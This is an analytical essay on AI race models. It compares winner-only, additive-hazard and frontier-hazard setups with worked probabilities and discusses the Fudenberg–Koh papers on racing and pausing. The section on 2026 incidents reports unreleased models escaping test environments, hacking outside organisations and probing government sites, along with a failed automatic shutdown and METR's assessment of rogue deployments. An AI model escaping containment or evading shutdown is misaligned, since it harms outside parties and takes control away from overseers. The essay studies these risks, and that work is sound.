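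Lawmakers and developers already treat internal use as a possible source of catastrophe, although their rules are not evidence that the danger is large. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insiders and against models that copy themselves out of the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also cover threats from inside the company in their safety frameworks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that policymakers and the public still have little information about internal use.

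A defender of the winner-only assumption could reply that the race ends when a developer has a working system, even if it hasn't been released. On this view, whoever first runs a system that can cause a catastrophe has won, even if the run was only a test. This reply works if the first system able to cause a catastrophe is also the first able to win the race. If a less capable system can cause a catastrophe, several developers may be running such systems before anyone has won.

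### What has happened, and what could have happened

In 2026, several unreleased models took unauthorised actions outside their developers' systems. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic admitted that its agents had also left a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

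OpenAI paused some training in August. On September 20, another of its research models got out of a restricted training environment. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again later that month. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to need further pauses.

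Safeguards can also be missing during ordinary development work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months.

These cases are strong evidence that a model can affect outsiders before its release, but much weaker evidence that it could cause a catastrophe then. None did damage close to the scale that race models assume, and in the government incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, its agents do not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. Switching off a filter removes a protection, but somebody would still have to try to make a weapon and succeed.

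METR studied the potential for larger harm more directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

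This is reassuring about early 2026, but METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The companies also had some influence over the exercise. They could withdraw without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant to its main assessment.

The companies' own assessments became somewhat less reassuring during the year. In its risk report of August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that staff were making heavy use of a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model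 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

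*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether the companies could safely release such models, or should train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources' fears don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they concern models newer than the ones METR examined in the spring.

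### When each claim is close enough to the truth

A modeller can reasonably ignore danger before the finish if it is small compared with the danger from the winner's system. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each carry a catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent a month for two years. Together, they have about a 7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. If the winner's system has a 40 percent chance of causing one, including the earlier danger raises the total only to 44 percent. If that chance is 2 percent instead, the total rises to about 9 percent, and most of the risk comes from work that a winner-only model ignores. The winner-only assumption therefore becomes less accurate as the finished product becomes safer, unless the work leading up to it becomes safer too.

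The first system nearly settles the outcome if the leader can use it to gain control before anyone catches up, and if rivals cannot copy it, steal it or deter the leader from using it. In a commercial race, a patent or loyal customers may be enough to win, but neither would stop a losing firm from running a dangerous system.

A modeller can leave out later systems if the winner is able and willing to block the dangerous ones, or if its safety methods spread quickly enough to make them harmless. To block them, the winner would first have to find them. Bostrom thought that very large projects might be easy to monitor, but small ones designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. A winner with a safe system but only a modest lead might be unable to stop a less careful follower from causing a catastrophe.

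## Models in which every developer's work is dangerous

If work in progress can cause a catastrophe, a developer can end the race either by finishing safely or by causing a catastrophe before it finishes. The simplest model of this hazard gives each developer i a constant success rate, aᵢ, at which it finishes a system that works safely, and a constant hazard rate, hᵢ, at which its work causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The race ends when any developer first succeeds or causes a catastrophe.

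### Working out the risk

A success rate of 0.50 a year means that the chance of success over any very short period is 0.50 times the length of that period in years, or about 0.14 percent on any given day. A developer working alone at that rate, with no hazard, would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding within a year, not 50 percent, and would need two years on average.

Let R be the sum of all the developers' success rates and hazard rates. The probability that the race is still going after t years is exp(−Rt). A catastrophe can end the race in a short interval dt after that only if the race has lasted that long and somebody's hazard then strikes, which has probability exp(−Rt) × Σhᵢ × dt, where Σ means the sum over all developers. Adding up these probabilities over every interval from the start onwards requires the area under the curve exp(−Rt), which is 1/R. Therefore

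probability of catastrophe = Σhᵢ / Σ(aᵢ + hᵢ).

The same area is also the average time that the race lasts:

expected length = 1 / Σ(aᵢ + hᵢ).

The probability of catastrophe is therefore exactly the total hazard rate times the expected length of the race, because the expected length already accounts for races that a catastrophe cuts short. The formula 1 − exp(−H) is for a period of fixed length, so it is not needed here.

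Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a success rate of 0.50 a year, a laggard has a success rate of 0.10, and each has a hazard rate of 0.05. The four rates add up to 0.70, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3 percent, and the race lasts 1.4 years on average. Out of 1,000 races, the leader would finish safely in about 714 and the laggard in about 143. Each would cause a catastrophe in about 71. The laggard causes half of the catastrophes even though the leader is five times as likely to finish safely.

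If the leader worked alone, the risk would be 0.05/0.55, or 9.1 percent, and the race would last 1.8 years on average. The laggard therefore adds 5.2 percentage points to the risk. This is less than the 7.1 points caused by its own accidents because the laggard sometimes ends the race, which leaves the leader less time to have an accident.

### When the two setups are the same model

The additive model can be mathematically identical to a winner-only race in which developer i finishes at rate Aᵢ and its finished system is safe with probability sᵢ. This race uses the Armstrong model's safety rule, but random finishing dates, instead of scores, decide who wins.

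Each time developer i finishes, a fraction sᵢ of the possible outcomes are safe and the rest are disasters. Safe finishes therefore arrive at rate Aᵢsᵢ and disastrous ones at rate Aᵢ(1 − sᵢ). Setting

aᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ and hᵢ = Aᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

turns the winner-only race into the additive model. Every possible ending has the same probability at every date in both. The two new rates add up to Aᵢ, so the risk becomes ΣAᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/ΣAᵢ. This is the average chance that a finished system fails, weighted by each developer's chance of finishing first.

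The conversion also works in reverse, with a finishing rate of Aᵢ = aᵢ + hᵢ and a probability of safety of sᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + hᵢ). Converting the example gives a leader that finishes at a rate of 0.55 with a system that is safe 91 percent of the time, and a laggard that finishes at a rate of 0.15 with a system that is safe two-thirds of the time. The leader finishes first in 79 percent of races and the laggard in 21 percent. Multiplying each share by the chance that the developer's system is unsafe gives 7.1 percent for each, and the same total of 14.3 percent.

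The backwards conversion broadens the meaning of "finish", because the laggard's rate of 0.15 includes accidents with unfinished systems. This matches the broad reading of the footnote by Armstrong and colleagues, in which anyone who causes a disaster counts as the winner. Under that reading, any fixed set of rates fits both setups, and nobody could tell which setup was correct from records of when and how such races ended.

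The setups can still give different answers when a developer's prospects change. In a winner-only race, a developer's hazard is proportional to its chance of finishing, as long as its finished system is just as safe as before. A developer that finishes half as often then causes half as many disasters. The setups differ only if hazard isn't proportional to the chance of finishing when every developer's work is dangerous.

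"Chance of finishing" here means a developer's own rate, not its chance of beating the others. If the leader in the example doubles both its success rate and its hazard rate, the laggard becomes less likely to win even though its own rates have not changed. The risk falls to 12.0 percent in either setup.

### A laggard with little chance of finishing

Suppose that the laggard's success rate falls from 0.10 to 0.01 a year, perhaps because its best researchers leave. If its daily work remains as dangerous as before, its hazard stays at 0.05 and the total risk rises to 0.10/0.61, or 16.4 percent. If its hazard instead falls in proportion to its success rate, to 0.005, the total risk is 0.055/0.565, or 9.7 percent.

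| Laggard's success rate per year | Risk if its hazard stays at 0.05 | Risk if its hazard shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.05 | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 16.7% | 9.1% |

In the middle column, the laggard gets worse at ending the race safely but no better at avoiding accidents. In the right-hand column, the laggard gradually drops out of the race, and the risk approaches what it would be with the leader alone.

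The difference grows with the number of laggards. With ten laggards, each with a success rate of 0.01 and a hazard of 0.05, the risk is 48 percent, although together they would win safely in only 9 percent of races. If each had a hazard of 0.005 instead, the risk would be 14 percent.

Which column is more realistic depends on why the laggard is behind. If it has fewer computers, it may run fewer experiments, each of which may carry some chance of a breakthrough and some chance of an accident. Its hazard would then be roughly proportional to its success rate. But a developer that is behind because it lacks good ideas can run just as many dangerous experiments as the leader. A laggard with a copy of an advanced system might also be able to cause a disaster with it, despite having almost no chance of producing the winning system.

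Many developers would probably fall between the two columns. Suppose 0.02 of the laggard's original hazard comes from daily work and doesn't change, while the other 0.03 comes from the chance that it finishes an unsafe system. When its success rate falls to 0.01, its hazard falls to 0.023 and the total risk is 12.5 percent.

A safety test just before release could catch an unsafe finished system, but it would come too late to prevent an accident during development. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that AI laboratories put less emphasis on tests just before release and more on earlier ones. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company. They should also forecast what future models will be able to do and avoid developing any that their safeguards can't handle.

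### Descent from patent races

The mathematics of the additive model comes from economists' work on patent races, in which only discoveries arrived at random. According to Reinganum's *The Timing of Innovation* (1989), Kamien and Schwartz described in 1976 how one firm should invest when invention dates are random, and Loury later solved the problem for all the competing firms at once.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race among n identical firms. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and a larger payment gives it a higher success rate. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Because success dates are random with constant rates, the first success arrives at a rate equal to the sum of the firms' rates, and each firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by that sum. The additive model uses the same two facts but also includes the rates of catastrophes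 in the sum.

Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. If each firm's work can also cause a catastrophe, the effect of adding rivals again depends on whether a firm's hazard is proportional to its success rate. Suppose the number of firms rises from three to six, and each firm's success rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15. If every active firm has a hazard of 0.05, the risk of a catastrophe before the discovery rises from 20 to 25 percent. If each firm's hazard is a quarter of its success rate, the risk stays at 20 percent.

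Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reversed the earlier result about investment by changing one assumption. Their firms pay most of their costs as they go, until somebody succeeds, and each firm spends more when it has more rivals. If a firm pays everything at the start, a rival that may finish first only makes the money harder to recover. If it pays as it goes, the rival's success also ends the firm's spending. When every developer's work is dangerous, the hazard builds up on the same schedule as these running costs, since it lasts until somebody ends the race.

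With a prize V and a discount rate r, the expected value of the prize to a firm in Lee and Wilde's model is V × aᵢ/(Σaᵢ + r). If every firm's work also carries a hazard, this becomes

V × aᵢ / (Σaᵢ + Σhᵢ + r).

The hazards therefore reduce the value of the prize exactly as a higher discount rate would. In the leader and laggard example, with a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 0.05, the hazards lower the leader's expected prize from 76.9 to 66.7, the same effect as raising the discount rate to 0.15. But developers don't choose the discount rate, while each can affect its own hazard hᵢ. A catastrophe may also destroy much more than the prize, and the formula leaves that loss out.

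Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their effort during the race. With perfect patent protection, more rivals lead each firm to work harder, but the opposite can happen if imitators also profit. The "Doomsday" in Reinganum's model is a fixed date at which the game ends, or at which the firms give up on the invention, and nothing the firms do can bring it closer.

### Rates that change during the race

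The additive model also inherited a weakness from the patent-race models. Because the rates are constant, a developer never gets closer to finishing. On its first day, the leader in the example, working alone and without any hazard, would expect to need two years to finish. After five years of failure, it would still expect to need two more. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

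In their first example, a firm's success rate rises with its experience. A firm with a tiny head start can then drive its rival out immediately if both would lose money by competing to the end. Constant success rates rule out this kind of exit, so the additive model is a poor guide to whether a trailing firm will stay in the race.

In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's success rate is the sum of a part from its current effort and a part from the knowledge it has built up, which can fade, for example when experienced staff leave. Constant-rate models are the special case in which past knowledge has no effect. In Doraszelski's model the follower eventually works harder than the leader, which fits at least some real races. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003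 and sped up sharply. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still finished a draft first, in 2000. A constant-rate model could not have represented either side's changes of pace.

A modeller could split the hazard in the same way, into danger from a developer's current work and danger from the systems it already has. A laggard that had nearly stopped working might then have a low success rate but still hold a dangerous system, which would be another reason hazard and success might not rise and fall together.

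Changing rates don't always alter the risk, though. If every success rate and hazard rate doubles at the same moment, the race becomes shorter but the chance that it ends badly stays the same. The risk does change when danger and success arrive at different times. The conversion between the two setups still works when rates change, because it can be done separately at each moment.

If nobody in the leader and laggard example can succeed in the first two years, but both hazards are present from the start, the chance of a catastrophe in those two years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 percent. Races without a catastrophe by then still have the usual 14.3 percent risk, which brings the total to 30 percent. If instead success is possible from the start, but the work becomes dangerous only after two years, somebody finishes safely before then in 70 percent of races, and the total risk is only 4 percent.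 Both cases have the same rates after the second year. For a real technology, when the danger begins may therefore matter more than exactly how large it becomes.

### Accidents with a common cause

Adding the hazards also treats the developers' accidents as separate events, but developers who use the same methods or suppliers may share the same flaws. In an extreme case, both developers in the example depend on one supplier, whose failure would cause a catastrophe. If the supplier fails at a rate of 0.05 a year, however many customers it has, the total hazard is 0.05 instead of 0.10, and the risk is 7.7 percent. This is lower than the 9.1 percent for the leader alone, because the laggard adds a chance of a safe finish without adding any danger.

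Developers may also share uncertainty about the technology. Suppose it is equally likely to be harmless or to give each developer a hazard of 0.10. Each hazard still averages 0.05, but the risk is 8.3 percent instead of 9.1 with the leader alone, and 12.5 percent instead of 14.3 with both developers. The laggard therefore adds 4.2 points instead of 5.2. It adds less because, if the technology is dangerous, the laggard's accident more often comes after the leader has already caused a catastrophe, and a second one makes no difference.

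Shared causes can also make the total danger greater than the sum of the developers' separate hazards. For example, a laggard might publish a shortcut that the leader is tempted to copy. The laggard would then raise the leader's hazard as well as adding its own, and a model that fixes each developer's hazard in advance would leave out that increase.

A model's results also depend on the unit to which it assigns the hazard. If each laboratory has a fixed hazard, splitting one laboratory into two doubles the danger, whereas the split changes nothing if the hazard is fixed per worker. Gan, whose calibrated model adds up the hazards of several AI companies, tries both a fixed total for the industry and a fixed amount for each company.

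### Can a weak developer cause a global catastrophe?

The additive model is most doubtful when it assigns a large hazard to a developer with little capability. Biological research is the clearest case in which a weak developer could still cause a disaster, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads in the same way however skilled the laboratory was.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include SARS outbreaks that came from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. The total number of deaths was modest. The risk from one laboratory in one year is probably low, but the combined risk over many laboratories and years is much higher. In 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on dangerous bird flu viruses modified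 to spread through the air between mammals.

Estimates of the hazard vary enormously. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, Lipsitch and Inglesby used data on laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. Such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. If all 14 bird flu laboratories each ran this risk for ten years, the chance of a pandemic would be between 1.4 and 13 percent. But Fouchier, who did some of this research, argued that with the special precautions in his own work, a pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years.

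These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so a precise total would be unreliable. They still illustrate the effect of uneven levels of care in the additive model. If 13 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier claimed and one had a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, practically all of the danger would come from that one, regardless of its scientific standing.

The comparison with AI is weaker because a pathogen can reproduce by itself, while a weak AI system may be unable to do much damage even if its developer loses control of it. Most of a weak developer's accidents might harm only the developer, like the personal setbacks in the model by Han and colleagues. If only one in five of the laggard's accidents in the main example were a global catastrophe and the rest did no lasting harm, its hazard would be 0.01 instead of 0.05. The risk with both developers would then be 9.1 percent,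 the same as with the leader alone.

A developer's distance behind the leader may also be a poor guide to how dangerous its system is. A developer that is a year behind could already have a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and its hazard should then be added to the other developers'. Under a frontier hazard, however, where only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, adding up the developers' hazards overstates the risk.

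## Models in which risk depends on the most advanced developer

Under a frontier hazard, a laggard's work is harmless in itself. But a laggard can still change the total risk, because the leader decides how far and how fast to go based partly on who is behind it.

Both of Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's 2026 papers assume that risk depends on the most advanced developer. *Racing to Ruin*, from July, also assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, lets firms change speed at any time.

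The July paper starts from a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh ask why firms that would all like to stop might fail to.

### When a firm stops for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms advances its technology at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a catastrophe can end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on the leader's technology and never falls as that technology improves.

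Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is considering whether to go on. Another short period of progress would raise all its later profits by some percentage, but would also put all of them at risk. The firm should therefore continue as long as

proportional gain in profit per unit of time > hazard rate.

If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, continuing is worthwhile for the firm. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits. The firm counts only its own lost profits, so a firm that also counted other people's losses would stop earlier.

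The laggard matters because its technology affects the proportional gain. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market according to a contest function like the one described earlier. With suitable values, a firm's proportional gain is 0.3 a year plus the share of the market that it doesn't yet have. A leader with 90 percent of the market has a gain of 0.4, while a firm level with its rival has a gain of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows about one and a half times each year. (The paper has no particular unit of time, so the years here are only for illustration.)

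Applying the stopping rule to laggards that stop at different dates gives these results:

| Laggard stops after | Leader stops after | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.9 years | 44% |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 54% |
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 64% |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 78% |

All the risk in this table comes from the leader. It rises as the laggard gets closer, because a closer laggard holds more of the market, which gives the leader more to win by going further.

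### How far the frontier goes

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when both firms choose their stopping dates and see each other's choices immediately, the leader's final technology in every equilibrium lies between two bounds, shown in the first and last rows of the table.

The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started, which is 1.9 years in the example. Any real rival is at least as advanced as one that never started, and in this model a more advanced rival never makes further progress less attractive. The firms also can't both stop at the same moment before the lower bound, because each would do better by continuing alone.

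The upper bound is the first date at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stay where it was. In the example, this is 3.5 years. Before that date, the firms race as if each kept believing, wrongly, that the other was about to stop. That belief would make progress look more profitable than it is, because neither firm pulls ahead.

The proof that nobody goes past the upper bound works backwards from the last firm still advancing:

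1. Suppose that one firm has already stopped when the other reaches the bound. The remaining firm's proportional gain is no higher than the hazard rate, so it stops at once.
2. Now suppose that both firms are still advancing at the bound. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and, by step 1, stop too.
3. A firm that stops therefore ends the danger while level with its rival. Going on would be worse even if the rival stood still, and it is worse again if the rival keeps advancing. So the firms stop.

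The same argument works for any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. Perfect visibility can therefore end a race without any agreement, but the race may end late. In the example, both firms stop at the upper bound in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, with a 78 percent risk of catastrophe by that point. If the firms always split the market evenly, whatever their technologies, they would stop after 1.0 years, with a risk of 22 percent.

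In another of the paper's examples, where two manufacturers use the technology to cut their production costs, the bounds are much closer together, at 0.51 and 0.59. A higher hazard rate at every level of technology never raises either bound and usually lowers both.

### Seeing a rival's stop late

The backward argument works only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the catastrophe can still happen in the meantime.

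Fudenberg and Koh study this with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, a proportional gain of 0.5 from a firm's own progress and a proportional loss of 0.25 from its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1, which is lower than the paper's assumptions allow, but the results used here stay finite. Because the hazard rate is higher than the gain, firms with perfect visibility would stop immediately. Measured in years of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop, 1.2 if both race forever and 0.7 if it stops while its rival races forever.

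With these values, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes 15 years or more, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this high because stopping together is much better than racing. If a firm stops first and the average delay is 15 years, its rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before the catastrophe, but that is enough to make the firm indifferent between stopping first and racing on.

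If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer that the other stop first. The first to stop gives its rival a lead, so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected amount by which the leader exceeds the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Faster detection therefore makes it less rewarding to keep racing and shortens the time one firm races alone.

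### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after learning that the firm had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it never stops, and they treat the probability that it is rational as the level of trust. Their formulas divide trust into three zones, with boundaries at about 9 and 17 percent for the values above and an average detection delay of two years.

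With trust below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Neither firm ever stops, and a catastrophe is certain.

With trust between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may both stop immediately, but they may also race forever. Stopping at an agreed moment makes sense if each expects the other to do it, but neither is willing to stop first and hope the other follows.

When trust is above 17 percent, a firm would be willing to stop first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out forever. This limits the probability that two rational firms race forever, which is at most 4 percent at 50 percent trust.

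That limit applies only when both firms are rational. At 50 percent trust, three-quarters of pairs include at least one crazy firm. Those races still end in catastrophe, because trust helps rational firms coordinate but doesn't stop a crazy firm from continuing.

The boundaries are low because the assumed hazard is extreme, with a catastrophe arriving after one year on average. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and rational firms would always race if trust were below 38 percent. The existence of thresholds is therefore more informative than their exact positions.

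Faster detection can also keep firms racing. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At a trust of 8.3 percent, rational firms can agree to stop together if the detection delay averages three years. If it averages one year, they race forever in every equilibrium. If it averages six months, detection is fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

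### Adjustable speed and a safety threshold

The backward argument also depends on stopping being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, threats to resume racing could push the frontier beyond the upper bound or persuade firms to stop well before it.

Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research or in institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, catastrophe occurs at a hazard rate that can increase with the gap between the two.

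A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which the firms' speeds depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and they compare two sets of strategies.

In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens.

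In the pacing profile, a laggard races until it catches up, and the leader does what is best for itself given that. If the leader is on the safety threshold, it may slow to speed g and stay there while the laggard catches up. If it is slightly above the threshold, it may pause. It may also race a little further before pausing, or never wait if safety is too far behind. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both advance at speed g and face no risk.

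A policy of restraint still has the laggard go as fast as possible, because under a frontier hazard the laggard can do so without adding danger. It also has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait when the gap is large.

### Three ranges of hazard

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth that the firms give up. Two firms that race together increase their profits at rate α − β, while two that pace do so at rate g(α − β). Racing therefore gains them (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and costs them the hazard. Pacing can be an equilibrium if

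effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth than one whose rival also slows down. It loses (1 − g)α in growth from its own slower progress, and because its rival keeps racing, it doesn't recover any of that growth from a slower rival. Racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

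Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. The lower cutoff is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Measured against current profit, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm. Pacing alone is worth 0.333 to a leader too far ahead for its racing rival to catch. The value of racing together depends on the hazard:

| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Result |
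|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing is not |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

At a hazard of 0.4, the firms prefer racing even though it will eventually end in catastrophe, because they value early profits so highly. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

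Expectations matter most in the middle row. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader can't bring this about by slowing down. In the paper's example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead could stay on the threshold until a racing rival caught up, and then race again. Waiting is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing immediately. The same leader would wait if it expected the rival to begin pacing after catching up. The laggard therefore affects the risk through what the leader expects it to do later, although nothing it does while behind is dangerous.

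Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace give up little growth. A lower discount rate can also help, because more patient firms give more weight to the high hazards reached late in a race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can remain even if safety advances at almost the firms' maximum speed.

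### Hidden capabilities

Firms might also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone speeds up. The threat works less well if a firm can build more capable systems in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model this secrecy by assuming that a system becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that races secretly therefore builds a lead before its rival can respond.

The three ranges of hazard reappear. Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is below some limit, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff.

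With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time. At that lag, a cheating firm gets 0.30 ahead before its rival finds out. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum lag is only 0.09, since firms have less to fear from the race that would follow. Racing together is still an equilibrium at any lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

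Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. But their July paper suggests that when trust is low, faster news can also encourage a firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. This problem does not arise in the September paper because its model has no crazy firms.

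The model with hidden capabilities also assumes that a system creates no risk until it is deployed. If undeployed systems can cause a catastrophe, secret racing is more dangerous for the firm that does it, because the risk begins before the extra profits arrive. That would probably discourage cheating, but any cheating that happened would be riskier for everyone.

### Does a pause remove the risk?

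The main model of *Racing to Ruin* has only step hazard, so the danger ends as soon as both firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which has only state hazard, a pause reduces the danger only as safety catches up.

A late pause is therefore much less attractive in the September model. Suppose two firms are level with each other and 0.05 above the threshold, with the values used above and a hazard of 0.9. Safety needs 0.1 units of time to catch up, and the firms face a 9 percent risk of catastrophe while they wait. They still prefer waiting to racing, but if they were more than about 0.06 above the threshold, they would race forever, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

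Fudenberg and Koh also examine permanent risk in an extension of the July model. There, the hazard stays at its highest level even after everyone has stopped, and safety never catches up. A firm then compares its proportional gain with

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances, and r is the discount rate. Stopping can't remove the existing hazard, so only further increases discourage the firm. If the hazard is severe but no longer rising, the firm has no reason to stop.

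This can remove the upper bound. In the shared-market example, the new expression never exceeds 0.4, while two tied firms each have a proportional gain of 0.8. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the expression smaller, which can prolong the race, because firms that already face a high risk of losing everything have less future profit to protect. In the September model, a higher hazard instead favours pacing, because waiting eventually leads to safety.

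The answer for a real technology depends on where the danger comes from. A pause would end the danger from training new, untested systems, but it wouldn't prevent someone from misusing or losing control of a system that already exists. Gan includes both hazards and gives them equal weight in the main example.

### Does a close second really add no danger?

The frontier assumption is exactly right if technology becomes dangerous at the same threshold for every developer. But if developers use different methods, each may have its own threshold. Suppose that reaching a certain capability carries a cumulative hazard of 0.5. Once two developers have both reached it, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent if they share the same unknown threshold and 63 percent if their thresholds are independent.

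Similar technologies can make a race more dangerous in another way. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy potentially unsafe AI too early, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated. Similarity may therefore make a laggard less dangerous in itself while putting more pressure on the leader to deploy early.

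Developers with the same technology can still have separate accidents. They may differ in how carefully they test and contain their systems, and a thief or careless employee could misuse either the best system or the second-best. The escapes from test environments described earlier involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, so serious failures of control aren't confined to one leading company.

The frontier assumption is more accurate when the laggard is far behind. Suppose each developer's own hazard doubles with every six months of progress. A developer six months behind then adds half as much hazard as the leader, while one three years behind adds less than 2 percent as much. For two developers six months apart, the frontier assumption could leave out a third of the total hazard.

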